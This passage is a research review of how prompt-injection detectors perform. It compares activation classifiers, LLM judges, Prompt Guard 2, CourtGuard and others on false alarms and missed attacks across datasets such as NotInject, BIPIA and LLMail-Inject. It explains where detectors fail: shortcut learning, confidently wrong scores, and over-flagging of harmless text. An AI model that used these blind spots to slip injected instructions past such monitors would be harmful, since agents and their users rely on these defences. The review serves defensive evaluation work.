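The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences mean little. The Enron row is the most useful for judging false alarms because all its texts are ordinary business emails. A team that relied on the first figure in that row would expect 8 false alarms per 1,000 emails, but the second figure corresponds to 174.

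Results on a left-out dataset also depended on which language model supplied the activations. The classifier detected 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks using activations from Llama-3.1-8B and none using those from the smallest Qwen model, though its results with both models were nearly perfect on the random split.

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports a similar drop for a text classifier. Accuracy was 100% on a random split and 75.5% when the test included three types of attack missing from the training data. The random split was easy partly because 70.1% of its test texts began with the same 50 characters as a training text.

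### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Suppose a developer collects 100 attacks from an email contest and 100 harmless questions from a help desk. Every contest entry begins with "Subject:" and none of the questions do. A classifier that flags any text beginning with "Subject:" scores 100% on a random test split of this data without having learned anything about attacks. The developer then tries it on 50 ordinary work emails, which also begin with "Subject:", and 50 injected bug reports, which don't. It flags all the emails and none of the bug reports, so its accuracy is 0%.

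Six of the datasets in Fomin's collection contain only malicious texts and five contain only harmless ones, so anything that identifies one of these datasets also reveals the right answer. Fomin trained a second classifier on the same activations to name the dataset a text came from. It was right 89% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

It is harder to show that these clues cause the drop. Fomin also built a classifier on features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into parts that are easier to interpret. Of the classifier's 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 lost at least half their weight when Fomin left out one dataset, which suggests they depended on it. But removing all 14 changed the average AUROC by only 0.1 points. Fomin thinks other features made up for the loss, and does not claim that the 14 explain the gap.

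Some of the drop must have another cause, since a left-out dataset can also contain unfamiliar kinds of attack. Accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that mix harmless and malicious texts, even though such datasets offer fewer easy clues. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, and none came close to eliminating the drop.

Leaving out one dataset at a time can also be too lenient a test. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together instead of separately, accuracy on the two fell from 71% to 45%, so training on one had helped the classifier with the other. About a tenth of the collection is harmless prompts that appear in more than one dataset, so a classifier may have trained on copies of the harmless prompts it was tested on.

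### One judge and four prompts

Fomin also used Llama-3.1-8B as a judge, asking it directly whether a text was safe. The judge needs no training data, but someone has to write its prompt. Fomin compared four prompts on 10,054 texts from three datasets of indirect injections and three of harmless text.

| Judge's prompt | Indirect injections caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 11.0% | 1.4% |
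| Mentions indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Tells the model it is a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

The model and the texts were the same throughout, so the prompt alone accounts for the range from 11% to 93%. Mentioning indirect injection improved detection, with more attacks caught and fewer false alarms. The analyst prompt mostly made the judge flag more texts, whether or not they contained attacks. It flagged 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails, which rules it out for an agent that reads email. A fifth prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but on the attacks the model's answers broke off before reaching a verdict.

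PromptArmor's results with GPT-3.5 also changed when its prompt included a definition of "prompt injection". A judge's published error rate therefore applies only to the model and prompt it was measured with, and a project that rewrites the prompt needs to measure the rate again.

### Comparing detectors at the same false-positive rate

The analyst prompt caught twice as many injections as the prompt with examples, but any detector can catch more injections by flagging more texts. A fair comparison therefore requires both prompts to have the same false-positive rate on the same harmless texts.

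Fomin's judge answered only yes or no, so it had no threshold to adjust, although it could have been given one, like the judges that Liu tested. The judge flagged 3.5% of the harmless texts when its prompt included worked examples, and the activation classifier flagged 3.4% at its default threshold. At these rates, the classifier caught 68.2% of the indirect injections and the judge caught 46.0%, a lead of 22 points for the classifier. When the judge was given the plain question on the full collection, both detectors flagged 4.4% of the harmless texts and the classifier led by 58 points, but much of that larger lead came from a poor choice of prompt for the judge.

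Matching the rates can also reverse a result, as it does for Prompt Guard 2:

| Detector | Harmless texts flagged | Indirect injections caught |
|---|---|---|
| Activation classifier, default threshold | 6.8% | 66.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 37.3% |
| Activation classifier, matched to Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 20.5% |

At its default threshold, the activation classifier seems far better than Prompt Guard 2, but it raises 17 times as many false alarms. At the same false-alarm rate, Prompt Guard 2 catches nearly twice as many indirect injections. Fomin writes in the summary that the activation classifier leads on indirect attacks when false-alarm rates are matched. That is true against the judge and Llama Guard, Meta's general safety classifier, but not against Prompt Guard 2.

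*Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) uses one threshold for all 16 of its benchmarks and, when comparing against a competitor, resets it to match that competitor's published false-positive rate. This is fairer than choosing a new threshold for every benchmark. But the comparison is fair only if both detectors screened similar harmless texts, because false-positive rates vary widely with the text. In Fomin's test, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the dataset.

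### Harmless texts with suspicious words

Over-defence is a detector's tendency to flag harmless text because it contains words that are common in attacks. Li and Liu, who developed PIGuard, built NotInject to test for this tendency. They picked words that ranked much higher by frequency in a collection of attacks than in a collection of harmless prompts. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise then removed words that had little to do with attacks. GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless texts, a third with one of the remaining words, a third with two and a third with three. An example of this kind of text is a question about whether it is safe to ignore a warning in some code.

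NotInject contains no attacks, so a program that never flags anything gets a perfect score. Its results mean little without a detection rate, which Li and Liu report for attacks from BIPIA and another benchmark.

| Detector | NotInject texts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| Protect AI v2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 13.3% | 79.1% |
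| PIGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 28.3% |

The first Prompt Guard flagged nearly everything, and Llama Guard 3 flagged very little. GPT-4o and PIGuard both caught more attacks than Protect AI's classifier and raised fewer false alarms, so catching more attacks doesn't always mean more over-defence. However, PIGuard's detection rate is based partly on results from BIPIA, where its training data gave it an advantage.

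Newer safety classifiers do better on NotInject. Granite, the worst of several tested in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), wrongly flagged 1.8% of the texts with one suspicious word and 10.6% of those with three.

In *CourtGuard*, Wu and Maslowski (2025) tried to reduce false alarms by using three copies of a language model. One generates an argument that a text is an injection, another generates an argument that it is harmless, and the third classifies the text based on both arguments. They compared this setup with a single copy classifying texts alone, using NotInject and 5,000 attacks from LLMail-Inject, a collection of more than 460,000 attack emails that people wrote for a Microsoft contest.

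| Model | Method | LLMail-Inject attacks caught | NotInject texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Single judge | 95.7% | 41.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Court | 73.8% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | Single judge | 59.8% | 9.4% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | Court | 14.9% | 5.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | Single judge | 17.4% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | Court | 25.6% | 0.9% |

With Gemma and Llama, the court raised fewer false alarms but missed many more attacks. The tradeoff was especially poor for Llama, whose court flagged 18 harmless texts instead of 31 but caught a quarter as many attacks. Phi's court, by contrast, caught more attacks with no more false alarms. Among the single judges, the model that caught the most attacks also flagged the most harmless texts.

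Each combination has only one operating point, so the table doesn't show whether a court separates the two kinds of text better than a single judge at the same false-positive rate. Wu and Maslowski also adjusted the prompts using Gemma on small samples from both datasets, then reused those prompts for the other models. Llama and Phi might have done better with different prompts.

Real prompts can be harder than NotInject's generated ones. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained a DeBERTa classifier that flagged 1.2% of the harmless texts in its ordinary test. It flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts from public collections, selected because they discuss security, system prompts or similar topics. No threshold brought that rate below 10% while keeping an F1 score of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test. A repository for security software would receive many texts like these, though the 31%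 is not an estimate for everyday traffic.

Shire and Kim also tested code, using harmless examples from a public code collection and injections written by GPT-4o-mini. A smaller classifier, DistilBERT, caught over 99% of the attacks in medical, legal and financial text but only 44% of those in code. A much simpler model based on word frequencies caught 92% of the code attacks, so DistilBERT missed attacks that could be recognised.

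### Four kinds of test data

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared detectors on four kinds of data, which they call regimes. One came from the three collections they used for training. The three unfamiliar kinds paired harmful requests with ordinary instructions, injections with NotInject's texts, and the attacks in Qualifire's benchmark with its harmless prompts. The table gives the share of attacks caught at a false-positive rate of 5%.

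| Detector | Familiar data | Harmful requests | Injections and NotInject | Qualifire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 94% | 52% | 60% | 29% |
| RoBERTa | 96% | 58% | 35% | 31% |
| Word frequencies | 62% | 28% | 54% | 15% |
| Protect AI v2 | 27% | 21% | 0.3% | 33% |

Akinrele and Gowda trained the first three detectors themselves and used Protect AI's as supplied. Protect AI's classifier caught the most attacks on Qualifire's benchmark but almost none when the harmless texts came from NotInject. At a stricter false-positive rate of 1%, DeBERTa's detection rate fell from 74% on the kind of data it was trained on to 10% on Qualifire's.

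Akinrele and Gowda also gave the word-frequency model extra signals for typical attack phrases, such as references to a system prompt. In the NotInject column, its detection rate at 5% false positives then dropped from 54% to 5%, because NotInject's harmless texts set off the same signals.

Akinrele and Gowda trained their three detectors on only 694 texts, far fewer than commercial detectors are trained on. DeBERTa's 60% result also varied widely across three training runs, with a standard deviation of 37 points. The ranking of individual detectors is therefore uncertain, but all three did much worse on unfamiliar data than on familiar data.

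### Letting a detector defer

A detector can allow texts with low scores, block those with high scores and defer the rest to a slower model or a person. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) treats this three-way choice as the decision a working system has to make.

Akinrele and Gowda tested a version in which a first model sent its uncertain cases to other detectors. At a 1% false-positive rate, three variants caught fewer attacks than the first model alone on all four kinds of data, even though some variants had better overall scores. This is possibly because different models' scores are not on the same scale, so combining them can misorder the highest-scoring cases, which determine the results at a strict threshold. Akinrele and Gowda also discuss sending uncertain cases to people but did not measure this.

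Deferring cases with middling scores helps only if the detector's mistakes get such scores. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) set thresholds for Protect AI's classifier and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 to flag 1% of one set of harmless prompts, then kept those thresholds for other data. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the data. On average, they gave the missed attacks a probability of 1% or less of being malicious, so deferring only middling scores would have let nearly all of those attacks through.

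A detector can be just as confident when it raises a false alarm. In one training run, Shire and Kim's DeBERTa classifier gave 32% of the harmless but suspicious-looking texts a score of at least 0.9, and only 5% a score between 0.1 and 0.9. Sending that 5% to a reviewer would have left most of the false alarms in place. Reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted for them.

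### When a detector only has to work in one place

A project whose agent reads only one repository's issues and build logs might argue that its detector doesn't need to handle business emails or password contests. Akinrele and Gowda likewise advise choosing a detector for the attacks and texts it will face. If a source never changes, a test on more text from that source is a better guide to the detector's performance than a test on other kinds of data. A company that screened only emails like Enron's could expect a false-positive rate closer to 0.8% than to 17.4%.

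This argument works for false alarms if the project has several hundred harmless texts of its own and their form stays the same. Shire and Kim retrained their classifiers with extra harmless examples that resembled one part of their test. False alarms on that part almost disappeared, but many remained on the prompts from public collections. Similarly, a detector tuned to one project's logs may start raising false alarms when the project changes its build tool.

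The argument is much weaker for missed attacks, because the attacker decides what to write. Most projects also have few real attacks to train on, so they have to borrow some. If a project combines its own harmless logs with attacks from a public collection, the format alone is enough to tell the two groups apart, and the classifier can learn the same shortcut as the one that flagged every "Subject:" line. Inserting the attacks into copies of the project's own logs removes that difference in format. The project still has to test the detector on attacks from a collection it left out of training to learn whether it recognises more than the borrowed attacks.
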